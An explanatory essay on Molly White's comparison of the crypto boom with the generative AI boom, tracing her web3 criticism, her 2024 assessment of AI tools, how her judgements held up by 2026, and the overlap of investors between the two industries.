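# Molly White's comparison of the crypto boom and the generative AI boom

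## What did Molly White learn from crypto, and how did she come to write about AI?

Molly White (born 1993) is an American software engineer and writer who became known for criticizing the cryptocurrency industry. Since 2023 she has argued that the boom in generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or video on request, repeats parts of the crypto boom. She points to similar promises, some of the same investors and, more recently, the same way of spending money on elections. But she thinks AI is more useful than crypto. She published her first full assessment of AI in April 2024, almost a year and a half after ChatGPT came out.

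White worked as an engineer at HubSpot, a marketing software company, from 2014 to 2022, and led technical teams there for the last four and a half years. She writes in *Issue 0* (2022) that she began writing Wikipedia articles, unpaid, as a teenager and later served twice on its Arbitration Committee, the volunteer panel that rules on disputes other editors cannot settle. She left HubSpot in May 2022, planning to rest for one to three months, but instead spent at least twenty hours a week on crypto. That summer she started a newsletter, first called Whitespace and now Citation Needed. Paying readers fund it, but anyone can read it for free.

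### The web3 pitch

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, so no single party controls it. White (2022), in *Blockchain solutionism*, a guest lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, asked students to picture everyone's checkbook entries in one database that anyone can read. People can add to the record but cannot change or delete existing entries. Because strangers run it, the system has to make honesty profitable. Those who maintain the Bitcoin record spend money on machines and electricity and earn bitcoin in return. On Ethereum, another large blockchain, they put up money and lose it if they cheat. A cryptocurrency is a digital asset that is recorded on a blockchain and traded for money, and a token is one unit of it. An NFT (non-fungible token) stands for one particular item, most often a picture.

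Web3 was a proposal to rebuild the web on blockchains and tokens, promoted most heavily in 2021 and 2022. White had ignored earlier crypto booms because speculation did not interest her, but the web did, so in late 2021 she looked for a definition of web3. She told Casey Newton, in *Why you can't rebuild Wikipedia with crypto* (2022), that she found many articles about companies and funds moving into web3 but very few that explained the term. She later called it "first and foremost a marketing term".

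White was puzzled at first, but she started her project because ordinary people were losing money. In an interview for the podcast Reimagining the Internet, *Molly White Thinks Web3 is Going Just Great* (2022), she said it had never much bothered her when an engineer lost a few hundred dollars on a hobby. By 2021, though, promoters were selling to people who did not know what a blockchain was, and many of them were falling for scams.

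### Web3 is Going Just Great

She launched the site of that name on 14 December 2021. It is a timeline, newest entry first, that goes back to the start of 2021. Each entry has a date, a headline, a category and a short account of one hack, scam or blunder. A "Grift Counter" with animated flames adds up the money lost as the reader scrolls. One recurring category is the "rug pull", in which the people behind a new token take buyers' money, drain the pool of funds that let the token trade, and vanish. White told Fortune (2022) that the site had drawn about 800,000 page views by the end of March 2022.

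Web3 is Going Just Great's *Bill Murray's NFT charity auction nets $185,000, which is then immediately stolen*, an entry from September 2022, describes an NFT the actor auctioned that gave the buyer the right to drink a beer with him while a painter painted the scene. It sold for 119.2 ETH (the token of the Ethereum blockchain), then about $185,000, and Murray meant the money for Chive Charities, which supports veterans and first responders. Hours later, a hacker got into his crypto wallet and took all of it. The hacker also tried to take 800 more NFTs from Murray's collection, but a security team moved them in time. Murray's team was working with the police and with Chainalysis, a firm that traces crypto payments.

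According to CoinDesk's *Hacker Steals Bill Murray’s Crypto After $185K NFT Charity Auction* (2022), the runner-up in the auction sent the charity 120 ETH to replace what the thief had taken. White left this out of her entry and also didn't mention it when she told the story in her Texas lecture three weeks later. Her accounting rules would still treat the money as lost, because the site's "recovered" column excludes losses that someone covers with new funds.

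White has never claimed that the site is neutral. Its about page, *What is this?*, sends readers who want an unbiased description of web3 to Wikipedia. She told Newton that her opinions show in which events she picks, but that she tries to keep each entry fairly factual. A collection made this way is good evidence that particular things happened and that some of them kept happening, but it can't show how common they were because it leaves out projects that worked or quietly did nothing.

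The running total calls for more caution than the individual entries. White usually converts tokens to dollars at the price on the day of the event, values a stolen NFT at what the thief resold it for, and revises figures as news comes in. In her answers to readers' questions on Web3 is Going Just Great, she concedes that dollar estimates in crypto are notoriously inaccurate, since one can rarely tell how much real money went into a token. Until July 2023, she left some of the larger collapses out of the counter because she could not show how uncertain their size was. The total stood at about $12.66 billion before she added them. In the first half of 2026, the site's table of losses totaled $80.7 billion. About half of that came from the $40 billion collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens, and most of the $40 billion was lost market value rather than savings people had paid in.

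### What she took from it

In two talks in the autumn of 2022, White used these cases to develop a broader way of looking at technology. The Texas lecture was for a course on "solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as if they had technical fixes. She began with two advantages that blockchains have over ordinary software. It is hard for any authority to shut a user out, and everyone can see that nobody has tampered with old entries. She then weighed these against the drawbacks. Bitcoin handled about seven transactions a second, and Ethereum fees had at times reached hundreds of dollars per transaction. Programmers who found a bug in code on a blockchain could not repair it in place; they had to release a new version and persuade everyone to switch. A project therefore made sense only if it needed the two advantages enough to accept these drawbacks, and she thought few did.

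In White's account, the founders of most projects started with a blockchain and looked for something to do with it, so they proposed blockchains for hunger, crop insurance, dating and dog walking. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which someone asks how to make a favoured solution work without stating the original problem. White illustrated it with a building where people complained about slow elevators. They were bored while they waited, so mirrors in the lobby stopped most of the complaints without the managers having to find faster elevators.

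El Salvador was her serious example. In 2021 the government made Bitcoin legal tender, released a wallet app and gave $30 in bitcoin to people who downloaded it. These measures were a good way to spread Bitcoin, but the country's problem was that Salvadorans abroad found it slow and expensive to send money home, and such transfers came to about a fifth of the economy. Bitcoin was one of several possible solutions, and White thought it a poor one. Its price had fallen from $45,000 at the launch to under $20,000, and many Salvadorans living in the United States without papers could not easily use the system because it required a bank account.

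White acknowledged that crypto had helped some people. Donors had used it to send money to Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and some refugees had used it to carry savings out of authoritarian countries. But she considered these isolated cases that would stop working if they became common, because a government that noticed many people escaping with bitcoin would crack down on it.

The complaint about solutionism is aimed at sellers, which limits what it can show about AI, because a tool that really did have hundreds of uses would attract the same pitches. A long list of promised uses is a reason to check each one, but it doesn't show whether the tool can deliver them.

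In *Is web3 bullshit?*, a talk at the Web Summit conference on 4 November 2022, White described a slide deck from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, which invests in young companies in the hope that a few enormous gains will cover many losses. In the slides, the firm attacked the power of "Big Tech" without mentioning its own investments in companies such as Facebook. It also praised OpenSea, a marketplace for NFTs, without disclosing that it had led several of OpenSea's funding rounds. So White gave up on founders and slide decks and looked at individual projects. Platforms advertised as helping artists were full of stolen art. Social networks advertised as free from censorship filled up with spam, and their users left. Some products turned out not to exist. When she or others pressed executives on this, they answered that the technology had potential. White said that one can claim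 potential for anything, and offered to make a pitch deck for steam-powered computing.

White had shown the same habit earlier that year, when Newton raised the argument that the world would have more Wikipedias if someone paid the contributors. She looked up Everipedia, an encyclopedia that rewards its editors with tokens, and found that two people had made six edits in the past hour, while the English Wikipedia was getting 160 edits a minute.

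White also blamed journalists. In a July 2022 interview with Current Affairs, *Are Web3 and Crypto Just a “Grift Pouring Lighter Fluid…”*, she said that coverage during the previous winter's boom had been about how much money someone had made, with little on where the returns came from or what protected buyers if things went wrong. Crypto promoters told people to do their own research, but most of the available material came from the promoters themselves. Anyone who held tokens gained by talking them up, while the critics mostly worked in their spare time. The following spring, she said that newspapers put the promise in the headline and the warning about losing all your money at the end of the article, which most readers never reach.

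### From the crypto crash to AI

The crypto industry was already collapsing when White spoke at Web Summit. Terra, a stablecoin (a token meant to stay worth one dollar), collapsed in May 2022 along with its sister token, Luna. Celsius, which took crypto deposits and promised interest on them, failed in July with a shortfall of about $1.7 billion. White told Current Affairs that many customers of the failed projects had wrongly believed their money was insured like an American savings account. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, collapsed on 11 November, a week after her talk. Web3 is Going Just Great lists the loss as $8.7 billion, of which $7 billion has since been recovered.

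At the end of the same month, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text. In March 2023, days before White was due to speak at South by Southwest in Austin, Tom Cheredar (2023) asked her in *Where Have All the Crypto Bros Gone?* about how much of the conference programme had moved from crypto to AI. She said that people had described web3 as a magical invention, but on inspection a blockchain was a slower kind of database, and "that same thing" was already playing out in AI. If you looked at many of the new AI tools, she said, "it's just a large language model".

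The two halves of that comparison are less alike than they sound. Calling a blockchain a slow database implies that other databases do the same job better, while calling a chatbot a large language model only describes how it works and leaves open what it can do. Cheredar himself wrote that the problems of web3 did not exactly match those of AI.

White had probably not found out yet when she gave the Austin interview, in the earliest months of the excitement about AI. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024), she admits that her ethical objections made her reluctant to try the tools at all in those months, and that when her first tests gave poor results, she was quick to dismiss the technology as more or less useless. Learning to get good output from a model takes practice, and she had no time for it then; she notes in a footnote that ChatGPT arrived while crypto was in "peak meltdown".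 In the interview, she applied what she knew about hype and headlines but did not follow her own rule about examining the technology itself.

For the next year she wrote little about AI. *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed in November 2023, addressed the subject only indirectly. It treated effective altruism and effective accelerationism, two philosophies then popular in Silicon Valley, as thin cover for the industry's usual impulses. White published a long essay on the tools themselves on 17 April 2024, and explained there that she had delayed because she was questioning her own "knee-jerk response". After so much time on a field that was nearly all hype, she wrote, it was "all too easy" to assume that a frenzy over another technology was the same. She then tested the tools properly and found them useful for some tasks, though she doubted that the benefits outweighed the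 drawbacks.

It is fair to judge her by that admission. Her experience of crypto gave her good reason to expect certain behaviour from investors, promoters and reporters, since many of them moved straight from one boom to the next, but much less reason to expect anything in particular of language models.

Her later work on AI has mostly concerned the people and money involved. In 2026, White announced in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that she was renaming a site that had tracked crypto money in US federal elections since 2024 and expanding it to cover AI companies. By June, Brian Merchant was introducing her to his audience as an "AI and crypto watchdog" in *The AI industry is pouring hundreds of millions into US elections* (2026). When Gil Duran asked her later that year, in *A weapon of mass corruption*, what crypto might be good for, she began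 by asking whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, a question she said applied to any technology. After the November midterms, White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) treated the two industries' campaign spending as a single story.

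## Does generative AI fall short of its promises as crypto did?

In an April 2024 essay, White argued that it does. She summarized her view of AI in three complaints that she also had about blockchains: both do much of their work poorly, neither can do what its creators say it one day might, and a good deal of what they do well may not be very beneficial. Anyone can test the first complaint, but the result goes out of date. The second is itself a prediction. The third is a judgment about values, so better models wouldn't settle it.

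### Three complaints and two concessions

White thinks blockchains have some uses. She argued in her Texas lecture that few projects need their particular strengths, and she often disliked the purpose of those that did, such as betting on token prices or making irreversible payments.

White found language models good enough for meeting notes, padded emails, long reports that hardly change from one to the next, marketing copy, and text meant to raise a website's search ranking. But she questioned whether people wanted to do these tasks at all. She reasoned that a meeting could have been an email if people need only the summary, and that if one person uses AI to write emails and another uses AI to read them, both could skip the emails.

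The parallel between crypto and generative AI is weakest here. Irreversible payments follow directly from how blockchains work, but pointless reports exist because managers ask for them, and a meeting summary is useful to anyone who wasn't there. White comes close to this view when she discusses spam. People stuffed web pages with keywords and ran content farms for profit long before ChatGPT, and in her account the models only let them produce more junk, faster.

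White conceded that AI tools are more broadly useful than blockchains and that their data centers don't waste electricity on purpose. Bitcoin miners compete to guess a number that satisfies an arbitrary rule, and the guesses serve only to make the record expensive to falsify. If miners buy more efficient machines, the puzzle gets harder. An AI company gets an answer or a picture for its electricity and saves money if it can produce the same thing with less. White immediately qualified her concession, saying she wasn't sure that a picture of a person with twelve fingers on each hand was much more useful than a bitcoin. Still, engineers can reduce the energy an AI task uses, whereas Bitcoin can stop wasting power only by changing its design, as Ethereum did when it gave up mining in September 2022.

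### What happened when she used the tools

White tried generative AI tools in her ordinary work as a writer and programmer. ChatGPT was better than Google at finding a word on the tip of her tongue. When she had Claude proofread an issue of her newsletter, it listed eight problems. Four were her own mistakes, and a fifth was a real error inside a quotation. The false alarms included correct 2024 dates, which Claude flagged as likely typos for 2023. She noted that older proofreading programs do the job well without inventing errors.

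White found programming "the far more compelling use case". The tools handled small chores that would otherwise have sent her to the documentation, such as database queries and repetitive test code. She asked ChatGPT for a short program to convert her blogroll, a list of blogs she follows, from one file format to another, and it worked once she filled in the file's location. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, did badly when she worked on a Chrome extension. It kept suggesting plausible code that did not work, set up the project in an outdated format and made up style names that looked like those of a well-known library, so she turned it off.

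White also tested a Microsoft Super Bowl commercial in which someone asks Copilot to write the code for a 3D open-world game. She typed in the same request and got an apology and a few lines of code that move a character around. She called the commercial "pure fantasy" and compared AI tools in general to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern.

Even so, she ended up with software she found useful from day to day, which had rarely happened with crypto projects. She warned other critics that if they dismissed AI outright, readers who had benefited from it would stop believing them. Four months earlier, Simon Willison (2023), an open-source programmer whose experiments she cites, had quoted Danilo Campos's warning that calling AI useless destroys a critic's credibility with everyone whose own experience disproves it.

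### The costs on the other side

White weighed these uses against the electricity and water that the models consume and what she called "ghost labor". Contractors, often for terrible pay, label the training data and do work that seems to be done by a computer, and some suffer psychological harm from the material they have to sort. Companies scrape training data from almost anywhere, without consent and regardless of copyright. Managers who believe the marketing push people out of jobs that AI often can't do. White wondered whether she ought to pay a human proofreader, even though she had never planned to hire one. She also listed abuses, including deepfakes, sexual harassment, workplace surveillance and biased policing.

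She judged these costs as "monstrous" as those of blockchains, and thought the benefits seemed small by comparison. But she didn't quantify either, so a reader who values the benefits more highly can accept her whole list of costs and still disagree. Her list also mixes costs that arise in making a model with harms that depend on how people use it. Careful users can avoid causing those harms, but they can't undo the scraping or the underpaid labeling.

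### Early days and inevitability

An inevitability claim is the assertion that a technology will take over no matter what anyone decides, so people can only choose whether to join early or late. At Web Summit in 2022, White recalled people telling her that crypto and blockchains were going to power the future of the web. Anyone who makes such a prediction has to explain why so little has arrived, and crypto's promoters said the technology was still in its early days.

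White attacked this excuse in *It's not still the early days* (2022). People had been using Bitcoin since 2009, the year Uber was founded, and Ethereum had launched in 2015, the year of the first Apple Watch. Other technology had changed enormously since then. White also rejected the reply that web3's ideas were newer, pointing out that the Mt. Gox exchange opened in 2010, stablecoins and NFTs had existed since 2014, and one of the first well-known DAOs, organizations that run on blockchain code, appeared in 2016. In 2018, Neha Narula of MIT and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian were already calling it early days. White asked how long the early days could last, and how much pollution and how many scams the public should put up with in the meantime.

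Promoters can use the excuse forever, so it is worthless as evidence. It can still be true of a particular technology, and readers can check by looking at what that technology has produced so far.

In *Effective obfuscation*, her November 2023 essay for Citation Needed, White made a different complaint about AI than she had about crypto. Crypto's promoters had used the future to excuse a technology that did too little. In AI, she thought, talk about the future drew attention away from harm the technology was already doing. Those who feared superhuman AI and those who wanted it as fast as possible both assumed it was just around the corner. If AI might turn everyone into paperclips tomorrow, or cure every disease, then ghost labor, biased algorithms and the rights of artists look like small matters, which suits the companies that profit.

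She is probably right that it suits them, but she gives no evidence that people who worry about future AI care less about its present victims. A belief can be true even if somebody profits from it. She also describes the predicted machine as "truly sentient", which makes the prediction easier to dismiss than it should be, because an AI could surpass people at most work without feeling anything.

Some chief executives have turned the claim that AI is inevitable into an order to their staff. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, wrote in 2026 that people had forwarded him four recent cases of chief executives telling all their staff to start learning the tools immediately or look for another job. Masnick values the tools highly, but he thinks nobody learns to use them well when forced to. He expects only that AI will survive the end of a likely funding bubble because people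 find it too useful to give up, a prediction that leaves each person free to decline it.

### Her judgements in 2026

At the end of 2026, less than three years after White's essay, several of her statements about what AI can do no longer hold. The boldest was that a language model doesn't think, so it could never produce anything better than "some mashup" of other people's thinking. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026).

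White made a claim about what the technology could ever do, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The proof combines methods people had already invented, as a defender of White might point out, but so do most human proofs. If recombining existing methods can settle a question that had been open for eighty years, then calling a model's output a "mashup" no longer implies a limit on what the model can find.

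The 3D game is no longer a fantasy either. Willison (2026) sees October 2026 as a turning point for "vibe coding" games, which means making them by describing what one wants to an AI without checking the code closely. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a fun and beautiful game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees. After three hours and seven minutes, Claude produced a playable game with 3D scenes, music and animation. The game is much smaller than the open world in Microsoft's commercial, but White's request in 2024 produced only a few lines of code.

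Her view of what AI can do for programmers has partly held up. She wrote that AI could be a handy assistant to an experienced developer but couldn't replace one, and that it was not going to "architect a project for you". Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Willison dates the change to November 2025, when new models from OpenAI and Anthropic could solve many harder coding problems. A year later, he found that an old prediction, that half of all engineers would write 95% of their code with AI, had come true among the engineers he could observe. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience describes writing their last line of code by hand in late 2025.

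Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026). The figure supports White's claim that AI can't replace an experienced developer. It is weaker evidence for her remark that she wasn't worried about her job, because a change counts the same whether a person typed two instructions or wrote half the code. A company could therefore need fewer developers even if nearly every change still involved one.

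Willison quotes an example of what the steering involves. Rick Brewster has worked on the image editor Paint.NET for more than twenty years. To get it running on WINE, which runs Windows programs on other systems, he had Claude write a 180,000-line replacement for one of Microsoft's graphics libraries. The rest of the program is about 700,000 lines. Brewster says the project would never have happened without Claude, but he had to watch how it managed memory and reject some bad design decisions, and he can't review all the code. Few interns could have produced this, but Claude still needed supervision, as an intern would.

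White expected "perhaps small increases in productivity", and only for people who fully understood the limits of the tools. But later in 2024, Willison quoted the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who estimated that the models made him at least 50% faster at writing code for his research and side projects. *AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu and colleagues, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. That is about a sixth of a forty-hour week, which is hard to call small. But saved hours do not turn directly into discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

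White's complaints about prose and reliability have held up better. She had tried a range of prompts on three chatbots, and the results reminded her of the sugary voice she and other waitresses used to put on for customers. Masnick has repeated a similar test as the models improved, and he reported on Techdirt in 2026 that AI still can't write his kind of article well, and that fixing and fact-checking its drafts would take him longer than writing. White also said she wouldn't trust a model with anything important, because every output needs careful checking for errors. Politico's management brought in AI tools without notifying the newsroom or providing human oversight. An arbitrator ruled that this broke the union contract and found "erroneous and even absurd" material in one tool's output, Techdirt reported. White's rule against trusting models with important work is too broad for work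 that people can check conclusively, such as a mathematical proof, but it remains sensible where nobody checks.

### Is it worth it?

Some of White's judgements do not depend on how capable the models are. She wrote that AI-made feature films seemed "neither feasible nor desirable", and better models could refute only the claim about feasibility. Nor would they answer her objections to scraping people's work without consent and replacing artists to raise profits. More capable models can also do more harm, since they can displace more workers and make more convincing fakes. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real women and girls in photographs. Techdirt cites a count by Wired of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

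Some readers agreed at once with how she weighed AI's benefits against its drawbacks. Ben Werdmuller, whose blog appears in the blogroll file that White gave to ChatGPT, had also found AI useful for proofreading, and wrote on the day the essay appeared that he agreed with "every single point" in it. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, quoted the three complaints and added "Yup. Pretty much." A writer for Conffab, a site for conference talks, was more hopeful. The writer, who used AI heavily, called White's position thoughtful and agreed that the technology was overhyped, but compared its familiar uses to storing recipes on early home computers and expected more transformative uses to follow, as they have in programming and mathematics.

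Willison and Masnick did not answer White directly, and in 2024 both held views close to hers on what the tools could do. Willison reposted, without comment, her line that a "kind of useful" technology can't support a hundred-billion-dollar industry. He is frustrated with people who insist that the tools have no real value, but White isn't one of them. He also shares her dislike of junk, such as the many automated replies to his social media posts. He had Claude build a tool that checks Bluesky accounts for signs of a reply bot.

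Masnick described his use of AI in the same month as White, in Techdirt's *How I Use AI To Help With Techdirt* (2024). He had a model score his drafts from 0 to 3 on six points, including the clarity of the opening and the strength of the argument. He kept humor as one of the six partly to check that the model would give him a low score when he deserved it. His human editors still reviewed every article. He called the tool "not revolutionary" but "pretty powerful" for him.

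By 2026 he was far more enthusiastic. He had an AI agent make a video conferencing system on a Saturday that he mostly spent building a fence, and his staff then used it for meetings. His 12-year-old made an app to study for a math test and learned the material partly by checking the AI's answers, though White had counted such checking as a drawback.

Masnick thinks the question is whether the person or the machine is in charge. He borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's distinction between a centaur, a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur, a person who serves the machine, such as a delivery driver constantly watched by cameras. He argues on Techdirt that employers who use AI to replace human judgement will mostly fail because the results are bad, and that critics should not mistake bad uses for the technology itself. White had already pointed to people losing work to AI that could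 not do it properly, so employers may fail too late to help the employees they replaced. Masnick's argument also weakens as the models improve, because it relies on poor results to protect jobs.

It also doesn't address the objections to how the models are made, which Masnick takes up separately. He expects people to rely less on the big AI companies as free models that run on a home computer catch up, and he mentions Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text for training. He admits that these problems are not fully solved. Running a model at home frees its user from the company that made it, and training on licensed text would meet the objection about consent. But neither raises the pay of the people who label the data, and a model run at home still took electricity to train.

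White has continued to ask the question in her title. In her September 2026 interview with Duran, she asked it about crypto and said that the main use was still speculation, but she did not say how she would now answer it for AI.

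## Are the same investors and people behind both booms, and will they end alike?

Some investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz, have put a lot of money into both crypto and AI, and some companies that used to mine tokens now rent computing power to AI developers. But many AI researchers were in the field long before the boom and don't want to be involved in crypto. How the booms end depends less on who invested than on how investors get their money back and whether customers keep paying.

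### Why venture capital rewards large promises

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension schemes, university endowments and rich individuals to buy stakes in young companies. Most of these companies fail or return little. A stake can lose no more than the fund paid for it, but it can gain a hundred times that much, so one such success can cover the losses on all the failures. A company that safely doubles in value makes hardly any difference to the fund's total return.

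An investor in this position wants to know how big a company could get if everything went right, and founders pitch accordingly. Someone who wants to rebuild the web has much more to offer such a fund than someone who wants to build a slightly better database, even if the plan to rebuild the web will probably fail.

Once the firm has invested, it gains by spreading the story. A good story attracts staff, customers and further investors, and when those investors pay a higher price, the fund can report a gain before the company has made any profit. This can mislead people even if nobody lies. A fund can sensibly back a company that it gives a 5% chance of success, but the public hears about the new era without hearing those odds.

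These incentives applied to Google and Amazon too, so they are a reason to expect venture investors to exaggerate, but they don't show which technologies are empty. Cory Doctorow thinks large listed companies are under similar pressure. He explains in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) that a share is a claim on future earnings, so when a company stops growing, investors cut its share price to a fraction of what it was. Executives paid in shares lose money, and the company can no longer buy other companies with shares that cost it nothing to issue. Doctorow thinks large companies therefore need a new growth story, and that critics who blame bubbles on greed or ideology overlook this pressure.

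### Who is left with the loss

Crypto investors could often sell much sooner than AI investors can. In a hypothetical example, a fund pays $5 million for 50 million tokens, or 10 cents each. Within a year, an exchange lists the token, excited buyers push the price to $1, and the fund sells all its tokens to the public for $50 million, ten times what it paid. The project still has no users, and the price drops to 5 cents, leaving the buyers with a $47.5 million loss.

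The same invented fund also pays $5 million for shares in an AI company. A year later, new investors pay a price that makes the fund's shares worth $50 million on paper. But the fund usually can't sell its shares until the company is bought or lists on a stock exchange, which can take many years. If the company fails first, the fund loses its $5 million and the later investors lose what they put in. Some of that loss reaches pension schemes and endowments, but nobody has sold the shares to the general public. If the company does list, it must publish audited accounts, so buyers can see whether it makes money. They may buy even if it doesn't, and they then bear the loss if the price falls, as the token buyers did.

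The difference isn't absolute, because some crypto investors agreed not to sell their tokens for a few years, and holders of private shares sometimes find a buyer early. It also shrinks as AI companies go public. In November 2026, Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, compared some of these companies' stock listings to speculative tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Arthur Hayes Compares Some AI IPOs With Speculative Crypto Tokens*. He also warned that AI infrastructure projects built with borrowed money could fail within 18 months.

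Audited accounts don't help people who don't choose which shares they own. An index fund buys whatever is in a stock index, so people who save through it own part of a newly listed company as soon as the company joins the index. Doctorow told Salon that early AI investors only have to sell before the ordinary people who end up owning SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, through these funds.

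### What White says about Andreessen Horowitz

White's evidence about investors mostly concerns this one firm. In 2022 she criticized it for praising companies without disclosing that it owned part of them. She made the same complaint about *Read Write Own* (2024), a book by Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto fund. In *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, published in Citation Needed, she wrote that the book was full of glowing references to companies the firm had backed, with no disclosures at all.

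She also found that Dixon never named a blockchain project that provided a non-speculative service at any real scale. The book's "Here and Now" section was four and a half pages long. His best example was Helium, whose users earn tokens for running wireless equipment at home. Dixon presented it as the most successful attempt at a grassroots internet provider. White replied that it offered a low-power network for sensors, not internet access, and took in about $1,150 a month in usage fees while investors valued the company at $1.2 billion. Andreessen Horowitz had invested millions in it.

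A year later, Dixon offered more evidence in *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon* (George and Dixon, 2025). He said that Helium now sold a mobile phone service for $20 a month, compared with $70 at Verizon, and that hundreds of thousands of people had installed its equipment. This is some evidence against White's verdict, but the people who installed the equipment are suppliers who earn tokens, so their number doesn't show how many customers pay for the service.

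Other reviews of the book were mixed. Roberts's review in Fortune, *In 'Read Write Own,' venture capitalist Chris Dixon makes a serious case* (2024), was favorable. In *Read Write Own, Reviewed*, Karpf thought Dixon himself was the book's biggest problem and described him as both the largest funder of blockchain projects and web3's most significant evangelist. These two roles are a good reason to check Dixon's claims, but they don't show that he is insincere, since someone who believed in blockchains might well invest in them and then write a book about them.

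Dixon argued that new kinds of computing can take decades to catch on, and gave AI as an example. In her review, White replied that language models had broken through because of better hardware, above all the graphics chips used to train them. She thought hardware limits explained AI's slow start but not crypto's, and noted that Dixon didn't say what was holding blockchains back.

She wrote about Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, a few months before the book, in the November 2023 Citation Needed essay *Effective obfuscation*. She said that going "all-in" on web3 had tarnished the firm's reputation, and that even he didn't seem to understand the decision. She listed this among several threats to him, along with workers who were organizing and legislators who no longer trusted tech companies. She read his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, as a wish to return to the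 days when people admired founders without question.

The manifesto mentions AI but never crypto. White did not note this, but The Defiant's *There is No Mention of Crypto in Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Essay* did. A spokesman said that the omission was unintentional and that the firm was as interested in crypto as before. Crypto made up about 22% of the firm's $35 billion in committed capital, or roughly $7.7 billion. The omission would fit White's point about reputation, but a firm with that much money in crypto had not abandoned it for AI.

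### Who else moved

The wider claim is that the people who promoted crypto moved on to AI. Other people cite Sam Altman's crypto project, David Sacks and the company CoreWeave as evidence, but White doesn't mention them in the essays discussed here.

Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin, now called World, which aims to let people prove online that they are human. It originally did so by scanning their irises with a metal orb. Andreessen Horowitz invested in it. Penguin Random House's page for Dixon's book, *Read Write Own*, also includes a blurb from Altman. But Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, several years before Worldcoin, so he didn't leave crypto for AI.

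Sacks, a venture capitalist, held a single White House post covering both AI and crypto under President Trump, and has since left it. The post is evidence that the administration dealt with the two industries together, but not that they work alike.

CoreWeave comes closest to a real move from crypto to AI. It began by mining Ethereum on graphics chips and now rents such chips to AI companies. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that went bankrupt in 2022, later leased sites to CoreWeave. Miners like these owned equipment, or buildings with large power supplies, that AI companies would pay to use. This reuse doesn't show whether the AI companies' products are good.

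David Gerard, a longtime critic of crypto, takes a harsher view. The 1/200 podcast interview *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash* describes his argument as being about the "continuity of grift" between crypto and AI. Gerard followed the promoters from crypto to AI and started a blog called Pivot to AI. White has also turned her attention from crypto to AI, so the move alone is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

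Some people in AI dislike being grouped with crypto. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) quotes Tricia Wang, who has worked in Bay Area technology for many years, as saying that "AI people hate crypto people". That is one person's impression, and it concerns the people who work in AI more than those who finance it.

Demis Hassabis is a better example. He founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google four years later and still runs it. In 2024 he complained that the money pouring into AI had brought hype and "maybe some grifting", as in crypto. He was objecting to its effect on a science he had worked on for more than 15 years. Sloan (2024), in *Is AI the new crypto?*, adds that some criminals were using AI for fraud, for instance by cloning the voices of people's relatives. Hassabis does have an interest here, since a large established lab gains if investors distrust its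 newer rivals. Still, his remark supports White's view of the promoters, but not the idea that AI itself resembles a crypto token.

Dixon offers a different reason for investing in both. He argued that technologies arrive in groups and strengthen each other, as smartphones, social networks and cloud computing did. He said AI has striking uses, but ChatGPT doesn't become more valuable to each user as more people join, while crypto is good at starting networks that do. He wants blockchains to record who owns an image and on what terms others may reuse it, and to match people who have spare computers with start-ups that need them. His firm has invested in both ideas.

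White's old test applies here, which is whether the project needs a blockchain enough to put up with its drawbacks. A permanent record of who registered a picture doesn't show who made it, and she had found NFT platforms full of stolen art. World now accepts passports as well as iris scans, so it relies partly on governments, the kind of authority blockchains were meant to replace. AI companies found their customers without crypto, though Dixon may be right that some AI services will use it.

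Doctorow rejects judging AI by the people behind it. He noted in Salon that William Shockley, a pioneer of the semiconductor industry, was an ardent eugenicist. He argues that terrible people helped make many ordinary technologies, and that critics who treat AI as uniquely wicked help its salesmen by making it sound extraordinary.

### Can a "kind of useful" tool support the industry?

In April 2024 White wrote that "you can't build a hundred-billion-dollar industry" around a technology that is kind of useful, mostly for mundane things. She didn't say whether she meant yearly revenue, investment or the value of the companies.

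The industry has passed that mark on any of these measures. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted about $100 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Annualized revenue estimates what a company would take in over a year at its current rate. White's statement was wrong as a forecast about the AI industry.

It may still be right as a general rule, because the tools have improved a lot since she called them "kind of useful". Revenue on this scale is evidence that customers now find them more useful than she did, though some may be experimenting or following fashion. *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst* (Kilian, 2026) quotes Doctorow on an MIT study that found no measurable effect on profit in 95% of commercial AI projects. Customers who see no such effect might eventually cancel.

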